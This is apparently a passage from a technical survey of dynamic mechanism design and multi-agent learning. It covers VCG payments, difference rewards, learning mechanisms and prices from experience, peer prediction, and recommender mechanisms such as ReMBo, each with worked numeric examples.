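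Bergemann and Välimäki derive a simple payment rule in which the agent who acts pays $(1 - \gamma)V_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ and the others pay nothing. In the machine example, agent 1 pays 0.9 for each period in which it acts. It loses 0.4 on average in the first test. If the machine works, which happens half the time, agent 1 then earns 0.1 in every later period. Its expected gain is $-0.4 + 0.9 \cdot 0.5 \cdot 1 = 0.05$, which equals the amount the test adds to the group's total of 9. If the machine yields 0, agent 1 is better off reporting this, because it would lose 0.9 in each further period in which it acted.

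In the learning mechanism, the planner's choices depend only on the reported indices, so an agent has no strict reason to report its beliefs correctly. To address this, Cavallo and colleagues suggest random consistency checks with fines. Another weakness is that the charges come from simulations based on the initial beliefs. If these beliefs are vague, a charge may be little better than a guess, and agents may find that they have paid far too much.

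### When one agent's type affects another's value

So far, each agent's reward has depended only on its own type. VCG payments can fail when it also depends on what other agents know. Suppose plan A is worth 3 to agent 1, and plan B is worth either 4 or 1 to agent 2, with equal probability, but only agent 1 knows which. If agent 1 reports that B is worth 4, the planner picks B and agent 1 gets nothing. If it reports 1, the planner picks A and charges it 1, which leaves it with 2. Agent 1 therefore always reports 1, and the average total reward is 3 instead of 3.5. The payments fail because agent 1's report now determines how much it is charged.

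*Efficient dynamic mechanisms with interdependent valuations* (He and Li, 2016) reviews results showing that efficient honest mechanisms are almost always impossible in such settings if the private information is independent and has several dimensions. Claudio Mezzetti showed in 2004 that a planner can get around this by delaying the payments until the agents have seen their actual rewards. In the example, the planner could pay agent 1 whatever agent 2 turns out to receive. If B is worth 4, agent 1 gets 4 by being honest and 3 by lying. If B is worth 1, agent 1 gets 3 by being honest and 1 by lying.

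This solution suits repeated interaction, where agents usually learn their rewards from one period before the next. *Dynamic Mechanism Design for Markets with Strategic Resources* (2012) applies the two-stage procedure in every round. He and Li also balance the budget in every period, by making the other agents fund each agent's payment. Their mechanism requires that agents' types change independently of one another, given the planner's decisions. It also relies on agents to report their actual rewards. An agent's report of its rewards doesn't affect its own payments, so it gains nothing from either lying or honesty, and a small bribe could be enough to change the report.

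### The same formula as a training signal

If a designer trains the agents, a payment can simply be a term in their reward. Cooperative reinforcement learning uses such a term to solve the credit assignment problem, which is to work out how much each agent contributed to a shared reward. If $G(a)$ is the team's reward for the joint action $a$, agent $i$'s difference reward is

$$D_i(a) = G(a) - G(c_i, a_{-i}),$$

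where $c_i$ is a fixed default action, such as doing nothing. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* presents an early version called the wonderful life utility, which compares the world with one in which the agent "had never existed".

Garrido-Merchán points out that the difference reward is the VCG formula. In both cases, an agent receives the group's total minus a term that it cannot influence. In the A-or-B example, suppose agent 1's action is its report and the default is its absence. If agent 1 truthfully reports a value of 3, the group gets 3. Without agent 1, the group would get 2, so the difference reward is 1, the same as agent 1's payoff after the VCG payment. In practice, the numbers can differ because difference rewards usually keep the other agents' actions fixed, while VCG payments let the others reorganise. Either way, subtracting the term doesn't change how the agent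 ranks its own choices.

The two uses rely on different parts of the formula. The VCG payment gives a self-interested agent a reason to increase the group's total. Agents with a shared reward already have that reason, and the subtracted term makes it easier for them to learn. Suppose each of 100 agents randomly adds 0 or 1 to the team's reward. An agent's own choice changes the reward by 1, but the others' choices add noise with a standard deviation of about 5. The difference reward removes this noise because it equals the agent's own contribution.

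*Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes an alternative, the aristocrat utility, which subtracts the average result over the agent's possible actions instead of the result of a default action. It gives a clearer signal but is harder to compute.

Difference rewards have a similar budget problem. In one of Garrido-Merchán's examples, three agents together produce 14, but their difference rewards are 6, 6 and 3, which add up to 15. A planner that had to pay these amounts would be short by 1. The excess does no harm when the rewards serve only as training signals, because each agent just uses them to compare its own actions.

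*Economy of Minds* (2026) uses actual payments between AI agents as a training signal. The agents bid for the right to act, and each winner pays its bid to the previous winner, so credit passes back to earlier agents. If the next bid equals the expected value of continuing, discounted by one period, the previous agent receives the same signal that standard reinforcement learning would give it. This result assumes that bids are accurate and does not show that agents will learn to bid accurately.

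## Learning the plan and the payments from experience

The payments described so far require a planner that knows how the environment changes and what each type of agent gets from each action. A planner without this knowledge has to estimate both the best plan and the payments, and errors in the payments can make lying worthwhile.

Lyu, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Dynamic Mechanisms in Unknown Environments*, study a version with simpler private information. Each agent's type is its reward function, which never changes. The planner sees the state and chooses every action, and each agent reports its reward after each action. There are $T$ rounds of $H$ steps, each round starting from the same state. If the planner knew the model, VCG payments would make honest reporting a dominant strategy.

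### Why learning strains truthfulness

Suppose the choice between plans A and B arises in a million rounds. Plan A gives agent 1 an average reward of 3, and plan B gives agent 2 an average reward of 2. Both rewards vary from round to round with a standard deviation of 1, and nobody knows the averages. The planner should always pick A and charge agent 1 a payment of 2 per round, which is the average reward agent 2 loses.

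An ordinary learner needs only a few dozen trials of B to learn that A is better, and then it almost stops trying B. But the charge depends on the value of B. After 100 trials, the planner's estimate of that value is typically off by about 0.1, which adds up to 100,000 over a million rounds. After 10,000 trials, the error is about 0.01, or 10,000 in total, but the group also loses 10,000 in reward because each trial gives up 1. In general, over $T$ rounds, $n$ trials give up about $n$ in reward and leave a total error of about $T/\sqrt{n}$ in the charges. The best $n$ and the resulting loss are therefore both of order $T^{2/3}$.

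If agent 1 is absent, the best policy is to always pick B. Each agent's charge depends on a leave-one-out policy like this, which a learner doesn't need to run if it is only looking for the best plan.

Agents can also influence which data the planner collects. If the first trials of B go badly, the planner may estimate its value at 1 instead of 2. Agent 1 would then want the planner to stop testing B, because further tests would raise the charge. If the planner decides what to test by comparing estimated rewards, agent 1 can end the tests early by exaggerating its reward from A.

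### Exploring before charging

Lyu and colleagues deal with both problems by separating exploration from pricing. They assume that $d$ known numbers, called features, describe each combination of state and action, and that expected rewards and transition probabilities are linear in these features. Their learner works as follows:

1. For the first $K = T^{2/3}$ rounds, the planner charges nothing. It seeks out combinations of features it knows little about, whatever rewards the agents report, but it records the reports.
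2. From these data, it computes the plan with the highest estimated total reward.
3. For each agent $i$, it repeats the computation without that agent's rewards. This gives an estimate $F_i$ of the most the others could get.
4. It estimates what the others get under the plan from step 2 and calls this $G_i$.
5. In the remaining rounds, it carries out the plan and charges each agent $F_i - G_i$.

The estimates come from least-squares value iteration, which starts at the last step of a round and works backwards. At step $h$, it finds the weights

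$$w_h = \arg\min_w \sum_\tau \big[r_h^\tau + V_{h+1}(s_{h+1}^\tau) - w^\top \phi(s_h^\tau, a_h^\tau)\big]^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2,$$

where $\tau$ runs over the recorded rounds, $\phi$ is the list of features, $r_h^\tau$ is the total reported reward and $V_{h+1}$ is the value already estimated for the next step. The last term keeps the weights small when data are scarce. The planner then adds a bonus of $\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top \Lambda_h^{-1} \phi}$ to the estimated value of each action. The matrix $\Lambda_h$ sums up how often each combination of features occurs in the data, so the bonus is large for rare combinations. In step 1, the planner pursues a scaled version of this bonus instead of the agents' rewards. This is known as reward-free exploration.

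The learner's regret is its total shortfall compared with the exact mechanism. Welfare regret is the shortfall in the group's total reward, an agent's regret is the shortfall in its reward minus payments, and the planner's regret is the shortfall in its own reward plus the payments it receives. Lyu and colleagues prove that if every agent reports honestly, all three are at most of order $T^{2/3}$ over $T$ rounds, up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that no algorithm can keep all three below this order in every problem of this kind. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no prices to estimate, achieves order $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, ignoring constants, $T^{2/3}$ is 10,000 and $\sqrt{T}$ is 1,000.

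However, the proof bounds the estimation error per round by a quantity of order $\sqrt{d^3H^6/K}$, which shows how the error shrinks but gives little indication of how well the learner would do in practice. With ten features, ten steps and three agents, and rewards of at most 1 per step for each agent and the planner, nobody could lose more than 40 in a round. The bound falls below 40 only after about 500 million rounds, even without the constants and logarithms.

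### How estimation error limits the gain from lying

Let $v(\pi)$ be agent $i$'s true value for plan $\pi$, and let $W(\pi)$ be the value to everyone else according to their reports. Suppose that all the planner's estimates are within $e$ of the correct values when agent $i$ is honest, and that its estimate $G(\pi)$ of $W(\pi)$ is also within $e$ when agent $i$ lies. After paying $F - G(\pi)$, agent $i$ is left with

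$$U(\pi) = v(\pi) + G(\pi) - F.$$

If agent $i$ is honest, the planner picks the plan $\hat\pi$ with the highest estimate of $v + W$. Each estimate is off by at most $e$, so no other plan $\pi'$ can beat $\hat\pi$ by more than $2e$ in true $v + W$. A lie can only make the planner choose some other plan $\pi'$, and therefore

$$U(\pi') - U(\hat\pi) \le \big[v(\pi') + W(\pi') + e\big] - \big[v(\hat\pi) + W(\hat\pi) - e\big] \le 4e.$$

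This argument requires that the lie leave $F$ unchanged. Reward-free exploration ensures this if the other agents don't react to agent $i$'s reports, because the data about them are then the same whether or not agent $i$ lies. Lyu and colleagues also consider a planner that keeps learning after the exploration phase. A lie can then change the data used to compute $F$, and the limit rises to $6e$, provided $F$ also stays within $e$ of its correct value.

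By similar steps, an honest agent with non-negative rewards loses at most $4e$ by taking part. If a lone liar gains from its lie and the lie leaves $F$ unchanged, the lie lowers the group's total by at most $2e$, because the liar's payoff tracks that total to within $e$. This bound may fail when several agents lie, since each one's payoff tracks a total that includes the others' false reports.

With $K = T^{2/3}$ exploration rounds, $e$ is of order $T^{-1/3}$, and the total gain from lying over $T$ rounds is at most of order $T^{2/3}$. Lyu and colleagues state the same order for an agent that reports according to a false reward function. But one step of their proof seems incomplete, because it bounds the benefit of earlier lies by the difference between the agent's favourite plan and the chosen one, and this difference need not shrink. The derivation above avoids this step if the planner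 learns only from the exploration phase.

### Learning from old records

Sometimes a planner cannot explore and has only records of past behaviour. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimism meets VCG*, give a method for learning the plan and the payments from $K$ recorded rounds. Its main principle is to compare plans pessimistically, using low estimates of their value, because a plan that the records rarely cover may look good by luck.

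Pessimism alone does not determine the payments, because each charge is the difference between two estimates, $F - G$. A low $F$ and a high $G$ make the charge low, so the planner bears the cost of uncertainty, while a high $F$ and a low $G$ raise the charge and shift that cost to the agents. Lyu and colleagues suggest the first choice for public goods and the second for a profit-maximising company.

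The choice of $G$ also affects the incentive to report truthfully. If $G$ is a high estimate, a lie may lead to a plan that the records barely cover and whose value to the others is overestimated, so the liar pays too little. A low estimate avoids this error, and the bound on the gain from lying then no longer depends on how well the records cover the plans a lie could lead to.

With good coverage and a sufficiently flexible model, the welfare losses, participation losses and gains from lying all shrink in proportion to $K^{-1/3}$, so halving them takes about eight times as many records. To get near the best total reward, the planner only needs records that cover the best plan. To set accurate charges, it also needs records that cover the leave-one-out plans, and a well-run system may produce few of these. Both this method and the online learner are supported by proofs rather than experiments.

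### When the environment never resets

*Online Learning for Dynamic Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanism in Sequential Auctions under Unknown Environments* (Leon and Etesami, 2025) studies a planner that auctions goods in a market that doesn't reset after each round. This makes manipulation more dangerous, because a dishonest bidder can steer the market into a bad state that may take many rounds to recover from.

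Their planner works in episodes of increasing length and uses one allocation policy throughout each. It charges nothing while the market settles into its long-run pattern under the new policy, then charges fixed prices. At the end of each episode, it solves one linear program for the next policy and one per bidder for the prices. Every policy gives each action at least a small probability $\delta$ in every state, so the planner can estimate the leave-one-out policies without running them.

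Leon and Etesami assume that, whatever the planner does, every state has at least some fixed positive probability of following every other state in a single step. This excludes lasting changes, such as a machine that breaks for good, and even gradual ones, such as stock that takes several rounds to replenish.

If all bidders are honest, each kind of regret is at most of order $\epsilon T + \delta^{-1/3}T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithmic factors and factors that depend on the problem's size. Here $\epsilon$ is the loss per round that the planner accepts to keep exploring. Leon and Etesami conclude that a planner that knows $T$ can achieve order $T^{2/3}$ by choosing $\epsilon$ of order $T^{-1/3}$. But a smaller $\epsilon$ means less exploration, which also makes $\delta$ smaller and the second term larger. If $\delta$ is proportional to $\epsilon$, the best order the bound gives is $T^{3/4}$,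 although a sharper analysis might restore $T^{2/3}$.

The theorem on lying covers a bidder that changes its strategy over time, for example because it is learning or planning ahead. In the long run, such a bidder gains nothing on average by lying, provided the other bidders follow fixed rules that depend only on the current state and allocation. The theorem on participation holds however the others behave.

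### Learning what agents expect of one another

VCG payments work because agents care about the planner's decision, but an agent hired to label images may care only about its pay and effort. The planner can instead pay it for agreeing with another agent, a method called peer prediction, but the right payment depends on how the agents' observations are related. *Multi-agent Adaptive Mechanism Design* (Han, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2025) shows how to learn this relation while keeping the agents honest.

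In their model, agent $i$ can pay a cost $c$ to observe $X_i$, which is its type for that round. The planner compares its report with that of a reference agent $j$. Let $R(z, x_j)$ be the payment to agent $i$ when it reports $z$ and agent $j$ reports $x_j$. If the planner knows the joint distribution of observations, it can solve a linear program that minimises the expected payment $\mathbb{E}[R(X_i, X_j)]$ subject to

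$$\begin{aligned}
\mathbb{E}[R(x, X_j) \mid X_i = x] &\ge c && \text{for every observation } x,\\
\mathbb{E}[R(z, X_j) \mid X_i = x] &\le c && \text{for every false report } z \ne x,\\
\mathbb{E}[R(z, X_j)] &\le 0 && \text{for every report } z \text{ made without looking.}
\end{aligned}$$

In one of Han and colleagues' examples, each image shows a cat or a tiger with equal probability, both agents are right 90 per cent of the time, and looking costs 0.1. An agent that sees a cat assigns probability 0.82 to the other agent having seen one too. The program pays each agent 5/32 (about 0.156) if their reports agree and charges the same amount if they disagree. An honest agent's expected payment is therefore $(0.82 - 0.18) \cdot 5/32 = 0.1$, which equals the cost of looking. The expected payment is 0 for an agent that guesses and −0.1 for one that lies.

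These payments leave no margin for overestimating the agents' accuracy. If the agents are right only 80 per cent of the time, honest work earns 0.056, which is less than it costs them. Payments of 1 and −1 would keep the agents honest down to an accuracy of about 66 per cent, but at 90 per cent accuracy they cost 0.64 per agent instead of 0.1.

Han and colleagues control this trade-off with a safety margin $\delta$, which is unrelated to the exploration probability above. The expected payment must be at least $c + \delta$ for honest work, at most $c - \delta$ for lying and at most $-\delta$ for guessing. Subject to these conditions, the program minimises $\kappa$, the largest possible payment or charge. If the estimated probabilities are off by at most $\eta$ in total variation distance, any expected payment is off by at most $2\kappa\eta$. The agents therefore stay honest as long as $2\kappa\eta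 \le \delta$.

In the cat-and-tiger example, a margin of 0.05 sets the payment for agreement at 0.2625 and the charge for disagreement at 0.3625. Honest work then earns 0.15 on average. This is 50 per cent more than the minimum the planner could pay, but it allows the planner's estimated probabilities to be off by about 0.069. If the two agents are equally accurate, that tolerance covers accuracies from about 85 to 94 per cent.

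The full method, called the distributionally robust adaptive mechanism, reduces the margin as the estimates improve:

1. In a warm-up phase, the planner buys the true labels and pays agents for matching them. This makes honesty worthwhile if the agents are sufficiently more likely to see the right label than a wrong one.
2. The planner then divides the remaining rounds into periods, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of each period, it uses all past reports to estimate the agents' beliefs about one another.
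3. It sets $\eta$ in proportion to one over the square root of the number of past rounds, chooses a matching margin and computes the payments for the whole period.

Regret is the total amount the planner pays beyond the agents' costs. The overpayment per agent shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$ after $t$ rounds, so regret for $N$ agents over $T$ rounds is of order $N\sqrt{T}$, up to logarithmic factors. Han and colleagues prove this bound and show that, with high probability, honesty is a best response for all agents in all rounds. They also prove that no mechanism that reliably satisfies the constraints can guarantee a lower order of regret. Regret grows more slowly than $T^{2/3}$ because honest reports reveal the agents' beliefs under any payments, so the planner doesn't have to try out inferior options.

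The planner needs some bounds in advance, for instance on how rare an observation can be, although Han and colleagues say it starts with no knowledge of the agents' beliefs. The warm-up can also be expensive. In their simulation, three agents with accuracies of 68, 70 and 72 per cent choose among three labels for a million rounds, at a cost of 0.3 per observation. The warm-up takes on the order of 100,000 rounds and each true label costs 3, so the labels alone cost roughly 300,000, a third of the agents' total observation costs.

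In all 1,000 runs of this simulation, honesty was better than guessing or lying by at least 0.074 per round. But the simulated agents always told the truth, and Han and colleagues calculated what the agents could have gained by doing otherwise. The simulation therefore tests the payments but not how learning agents behave.

### Agents that learn and plan ahead

The guarantees make different assumptions about the agent that might lie and about the others.

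| Guarantee | Agent that might lie | Other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Regret of the VCG learners | Honest | Honest |
| Small gain from lying, with resets or from records | Uses one false reward function | May lie, also by fixed rules |
| No long-run gain from lying, without resets | May learn and plan ahead | Follow fixed rules |
| Honesty in the robust adaptive mechanism | Considers only the current round | Honest |

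The last row's assumption that agents are short-sighted is important. Suppose agent 1 in the cat-and-tiger example garbles some of its reports until the planner believes the two agents agree only 68 per cent of the time. Without safety margins, the program would raise the payment for agreement from 0.156 to 0.278. Agent 1 could then return to honest work and earn 0.178 per image, for work that costs it 0.1, until the planner corrected its estimate. Han and colleagues point out that the margins can absorb a small share of false reports. This helps with agents that occasionally experiment, but not with an agent that distorts the estimates on purpose.

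None of these guarantees covers a group in which all agents learn at once. The bound of $4e$ fails if one agent's lie changes what the others report later, which can happen when they adjust their reports to the outcomes they see. Peer prediction also has undesirable equilibria that learners could reach. If both agents always say "cat" without looking, neither can gain by switching alone. They always agree and earn 0.156 per image, while honest agents only recover the cost of looking. The planner would notice the uniform reports, but its linear program may then have no solution, because such reports contain no information about what the agents would see if they looked.

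## Recommendations without payments

A route-planning app asks drivers where they are going and suggests routes, but it usually can't steer their cars or charge them for the delays they cause. Drivers may lie about their destination, ignore the suggestion or leave the app off. Game theorists call a planner with such limited powers a mediator or recommender mechanism.

Guresti and colleagues developed ReMBo, a method for training a recommender mechanism for Bayesian stochastic games. Each agent reports its type once, before play begins. The planner then recommends a policy to each agent and takes no further part. The recommendations are public and deterministic, and each recommended action depends only on the current state. The planner needs a simulator of the environment, but not explicit formulas for it.

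### Bluffing and backing down

Suppose two drivers meet where two lanes merge, and each can go or yield. A patient driver gets 3 if it goes and the other yields, 0 if both go, and 1 if it yields. A hurried driver gets 3 if it goes and the other yields, 1 if both go, and 0 if it yields, so it always goes. Each driver is hurried with probability ¾, and only the driver knows its own type.

Without an app, patient drivers always yield, so two patient drivers both wait and get a total of 2. An app could raise this to 4 by telling agent 1 to go and agent 2 to yield. If only one driver is hurried, the app tells that one to go and the other to yield, and if both are hurried, it tells both to go. Nobody gains by disobeying if both reports are true. A patient agent 2 has four options:

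| Agent 2's report | What agent 2 then does | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Patient (true) | Obeys and yields | 1 |
| Patient (true) | Disobeys and goes | 0 |
| Hurried (false) | Obeys and goes | 0.75 |
| Hurried (false) | Goes only if the app tells agent 1 to yield | 1.5 |

Agent 2 does not benefit from lying alone or from disobeying alone, but it does benefit from doing both, which is called a double deviation. Its false report makes agent 1 yield if agent 1 is patient. If agent 1 is hurried, agent 2 learns this from the public recommendation and backs down. A planner that tested honesty and obedience separately would wrongly conclude that the app was safe.

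### The conditions and the objective

Let $M(\theta)$ be the policies that the planner recommends after the reports $\theta$, and $M_{-i}$ the part for everyone except agent $i$. If agent $i$ stays out, the planner uses a separate rule $M^{\text{out}}_{-i}(\theta_{-i})$ for the others. Let $U_i(\pi, \theta_i)$ be agent $i$'s expected discounted reward under the policies $\pi$. The agent's gains from a double deviation and from staying out are

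$$D_i(\theta) = \max_{\pi_i',\, \theta_i'} U_i\big(\pi_i', M_{-i}(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_i\big) - U_i\big(M(\theta), \theta_i\big),$$

$$O_i(\theta) = \max_{\pi_i'} U_i\big(\pi_i', M^{\text{out}}_{-i}(\theta_{-i}), \theta_i\big) - U_i\big(M(\theta), \theta_i\big).$$

The mechanism is approximately incentive compatible if $\mathbb{E}_\theta[D_i(\theta)] \le \epsilon_1$ for every agent, and approximately individually rational if $\mathbb{E}_\theta[O_i(\theta)] \le \epsilon_2$. The maximum in $D_i$ also covers an agent that only misreports its type or only departs from the recommended policy, because $\pi_i'$ can be the recommended policy and $\theta_i'$ can be the true type. The maximum is taken separately for each list of types, as if a liar knew the others' types when choosing its lie, so the condition is somewhat stricter than a Bayes-Nash equilibrium requires.

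In the merge example, agent 2 gains $3 - 1 = 2$ if both drivers are patient, which has probability 1/16, and nothing otherwise. Its average gain is therefore 0.125. Agent 1 can't gain by lying.

Without payments, the planner generally can't get both the highest total reward and perfect incentives. Guresti and colleagues therefore subtract the gains from the total, with weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$:

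$$\max_M\; \mathbb{E}_\theta\Big[\sum_i U_i\big(M(\theta), \theta_i\big) - \lambda_1 \sum_i D_i(\theta) - \lambda_2 \sum_i O_i(\theta)\Big].$$

The weights set how much total reward the planner gives up for better incentives. Suppose the app told agent 2 to yield even when both drivers are hurried. If everyone obeyed, the average total would rise from 2.875 to 3.4375. But a hurried agent 2 would ignore the advice, and a patient agent 1 would now have a reason to claim to be hurried. The sum of the two agents' average gains from deviating would rise from 0.125 to 1.0625. If $\lambda_2 = 0$, the original app scores better on the objective whenever $\lambda_1$ is above 0.6.

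### How ReMBo learns

Computing $D_i$ exactly would mean solving a new reinforcement learning problem for every agent and every possible lie each time the mechanism changed. ReMBo instead learns approximate values alongside the mechanism:

1. One neural network takes the state and the reported types and produces an action for every agent. Further networks produce the others' actions when one agent stays out.
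2. For each agent, a value network $V_i$ estimates the reward from honesty and obedience. Another network, $Q_i$, estimates the reward from taking any given action now and the best actions later, while the others follow their recommendations. A third does the same for an agent that stays out.
3. The planner converts the differences between these estimates into penalties and adds them to an ordinary reinforcement learning loss for the total reward.
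4. It updates the mechanism to reduce the combined loss, and updates the value networks to fit the changed mechanism.

The penalty for double deviations by agent $i$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_s \sum_{\theta_i'} \sum_{a_i} \max\Big(0,\; Q_i\big(s, a_i, M_{-i}(\theta_i', \theta_{-i}), \theta_i\big) - V_i\big(s, M(\theta), \theta_i\big)\Big).$$

The penalty for staying out has the same form but without the sum over false reports. Both penalties add up the gains from all profitable deviations, whereas the definitions use only the largest gain, so a lie that makes several actions profitable receives a larger penalty in training. The cut-off at zero ensures that a large loss from one deviation doesn't cancel the gain from another.

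Recommended actions are discrete, so a tiny change in the mechanism network usually leaves them unchanged and gives no gradient. ReMBo gets around this with the straight-through Gumbel-softmax estimator. If the network gives action $k$ the score $\ell_k$, the estimator adds random noise $g_k$ from a Gumbel distribution and computes

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\big((\ell_k + g_k)/\tau\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau\big)},$$

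where a lower temperature $\tau$ makes the choice sharper. The forward pass uses only the action with the largest $y_k$. The backward pass computes gradients as if the smooth values had been used, which shows how to adjust the scores to make a profitable lie less attractive.

All the networks learn from one replay buffer, a store of past states, joint actions and rewards, so the same recorded step can help estimate the value of obeying, deviating or staying out.

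### Results in five games

Guresti and colleagues added their penalties to three existing learning methods and compared each with its original version, which maximises only the total reward. The methods were MA-TD3, which trains policies alongside value estimates; VDN, the value decomposition method from the Tiny Hanabi comparison; and DQN-T, a form of deep Q-learning with a team reward. They ran each experiment with five random seeds.

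| Game | Agents | Total reward with ReMBo | Incentive violations with ReMBo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Chicken | 2 | Somewhat lower | Lower, several times so for double deviations |
| Repeated Stag Hunt | 2 | Somewhat lower | Lower |
| Lane changing | 15 or 30 | Mostly higher, except with VDN | Lower, though plain VDN slowly caught up |
| Three destinations | 10 | Mixed | Lower |
| Intersection | 10 | Mixed | Lower |

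In Chicken, each player can dare or back down, and its type is either risk-averse or risk-taking. Two risk-averse players face the ordinary game in the payoff tables, but in the paper's text two risk-takers do. A risk-taker does better by daring, whatever the other player does. A risk-averse player may therefore want to pose as a risk-taker so that the planner tells its opponent to back down, as in the merge example.

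Better incentives can lower the total payoff, as in Stag Hunt. If a player that prefers stag meets one that prefers rabbit, they get 3 and 2 by hunting stag together. But the second player would disobey advice to hunt stag, because it gets 3 from rabbit whatever its partner does. The best advice that both will follow is to hunt rabbit, for a total of 4 instead of 5. If both types are equally likely, this lowers the average total by 0.5 per round.

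In the lane-changing game, 5 or 10 drivers enter at each step. Each has one of two private destinations and two chances to change lanes. The second lane has three times the delay of the first, but can be quicker when the first is crowded. Most ReMBo versions learned faster than their baselines and ended with a higher total. In the congestion games, travel costs on some roads rise with the share of agents using them. An agent's type is its destination in one game, and its starting point and destination in the other.

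Incentive penalties can't raise the highest achievable total, so wherever ReMBo did better than the baseline, the baseline must have fallen short of that maximum. Guresti and colleagues conjecture that learning about deviations fills the shared buffer with experiences that ordinary training rarely produces. But in their published pseudocode, the stored actions come only from the current mechanism, with some random exploration, so unusual deviations would enter the buffer only by chance. The penalties may have helped in another way, such as by moving the mechanism away from poor policies early in training. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

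### What the measurements leave out

The incentive violations shrank but did not disappear. In the merge example, no deterministic public mechanism removes them completely. When both drivers are patient, an obedient outcome requires one to go and the other to yield, and the driver who yields would rather have claimed to be hurried.

The size of the violations is also uncertain in the larger games. Guresti and colleagues computed the violations exactly for the two repeated games by trying every deviation, but for the larger games they estimated them with value networks at the end of training. If these networks fail to detect a profitable deviation, the mechanism looks safer than it is. The planner also trains against such networks, so it may learn to exploit their errors.

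Another weakness is the rule for agents that stay out. ReMBo trains $M^{\text{out}}$ separately, which lets it recommend whatever punishes the absent agent most. In the merge example, the app could tell agent 1 always to go if agent 2 stays out. A patient agent 2 would then get only 1 by staying out, the same as from taking part. But agent 2 is probably hurried, so a patient agent 1 would get only 0.75 on average by going, compared with 1 by yielding. Agent 1 would follow the app's advice only if the app told it to yield when it is patient and to go when it is hurried. But because the advice is public, it would reveal agent 1's type, and a patient agent 2 could then get 1.5 on average by staying out.

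Guresti and colleagues acknowledge that participating agents may have no incentive to carry out the punishment. They argue that the policies would be built into software that is hard to change during play. Their argument seems reasonable for cars that run the planner's code, but not for drivers who only look at an app.

### When no recommendation can help

Better training cannot solve every incentive problem. *When Is Mediated Communication Possible?* (Dai and Merotto, 2026) studies mediators that give private, possibly random recommendations. One motivation is software that collects data from competing landlords and recommends rents. In the paper's games, each agent's best action increases linearly with the others' actions.

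Suppose competing firms privately know their own costs. A firm with low costs earns more on each sale, so it benefits more when its rivals charge high prices. To keep it from claiming high costs, the mediator would have to get its rivals to charge more when it reports low costs. But a low-cost firm charges less itself, and its rivals' best response is to charge less too. Dai and Merotto prove that, whatever the distribution of costs, no mediator can do better in this setting than by saying nothing.

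If the firms instead know their own demand, a mediator can help only if the lowest possible demand is far enough below the average. When all firms report low demand, the mediator sometimes tells them so. This information compensates a low-demand firm for the lower prices that its honest report leads to. Even so, whenever sharing information could raise the firms' total profit, the need for honest reports keeps that profit strictly below what a mediator who already knew each firm's demand could achieve.

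Large groups offer another way to limit double deviations. In *Robust Mediators in Large Games*, Kearns, Pai and colleagues (2015) consider games in which each agent has only a small effect on any other agent's reward. Even in these games, a single report can switch the mediator from one equilibrium to another and change everybody's advice. The researchers therefore add randomness chosen so that changing one agent's report barely changes the probabilities of the recommendations to all the others. They call this property joint differential privacy.

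A liar then has little influence on the others' behaviour. Since the advice is also close to an equilibrium for the true types, the liar can gain little by disobeying. Kearns and colleagues prove, without assuming any prior over types, that taking part, telling the truth and obeying are all approximately optimal in congestion games. For other large games, their result requires a mediator that can verify types. The possible gain from deviating goes to zero as the number of agents grows. However, the planner can't choose which equilibrium it gets, so this approach doesn't maximise the total reward, which is the goal of ReMBo.

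### A mediator that acts for the agents

The merge bluff works only because agent 2 can back down after lying. If a mediator drove the car of any agent that joined, a patient agent 2 that claimed to be hurried would have to go, and would average a payoff of 0.75 instead of 1. The mediator could also carry out the threat against agents that didn't join.

Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023) train such a mediator in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. Each agent can either act for itself or commit, which lets the mediator choose its actions for a set number of steps. Agents don't report types, so the mediator only has to make committing worthwhile, and the method doesn't test whether agents would report them honestly.

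In the experiment's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two agents get 2 each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 7 and the other gets −5. The best mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both commit, and otherwise defects for whichever agent has committed. Without a mediator, the agents almost always defected. With one, each agent committed about 96 per cent of the time, and the mediator then cooperated with about 98 per cent probability.

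With three agents, maximising the reward of those who commit is no longer enough. Suppose each agent can contribute one unit, which is doubled and shared equally among all three. If two commit and the mediator contributes for both, the third gets $4/3$ by staying out but only 1 by joining. Ivanov and colleagues therefore add one constraint that protects agents that commit and another that keeps agents from gaining by staying out. The best solution is for the mediator to contribute with probability ¾ when only two commit, which lowers the outsider's average payoff to $\tfrac34 \cdot \tfrac43 = 1$, the same as it would get by joining. The trained mediator learned a probability of 0.774.

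The constraints raised the average reward from 0.65 to 0.89 with three agents and from 0.005 to 0.83 with ten, where 1 is the best possible. Like ReMBo, the method adds weighted incentive terms to its objective, but it adjusts the weights during training, raising a weight while its constraint is violated and lowering it when there is slack.

Longer commitments also raised the average reward. In a ten-turn version with three agents, it was 0.48 when agents could leave after every turn and 0.99 when they had to commit for the whole game. An agent that commits for longer can accept a loss on one turn in return for a gain on another. But users may be unwilling to give up control for that long, and these games were so simple that the best joint policy was obvious.

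The mediator in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) has much less power and chooses only which agent moves first. If moving first is an advantage, the mediator can reward agents for past fairness by letting them lead again. This made rewards more equal in the experiments, but the method doesn't deal with private types either.

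### Private advice at every step

Public, deterministic recommendations are easy to implement, but they make lying easier. In the merge example, suppose the app shows each driver only its own recommendation and flips a coin to decide which of two patient drivers goes. An honest patient driver now gets $\tfrac14 \cdot 2 + \tfrac34 \cdot 1 = 1.25$ on average. If it claims to be hurried, the app always recommends going, which reveals nothing about the other driver. It then gets 0.75 by going and 1 by yielding, so honesty is best. The average total is still 2.875, but this scheme depends on keeping the recommendations private. If they leaked, a patient driver could again get 1.5 by claiming to be hurried.

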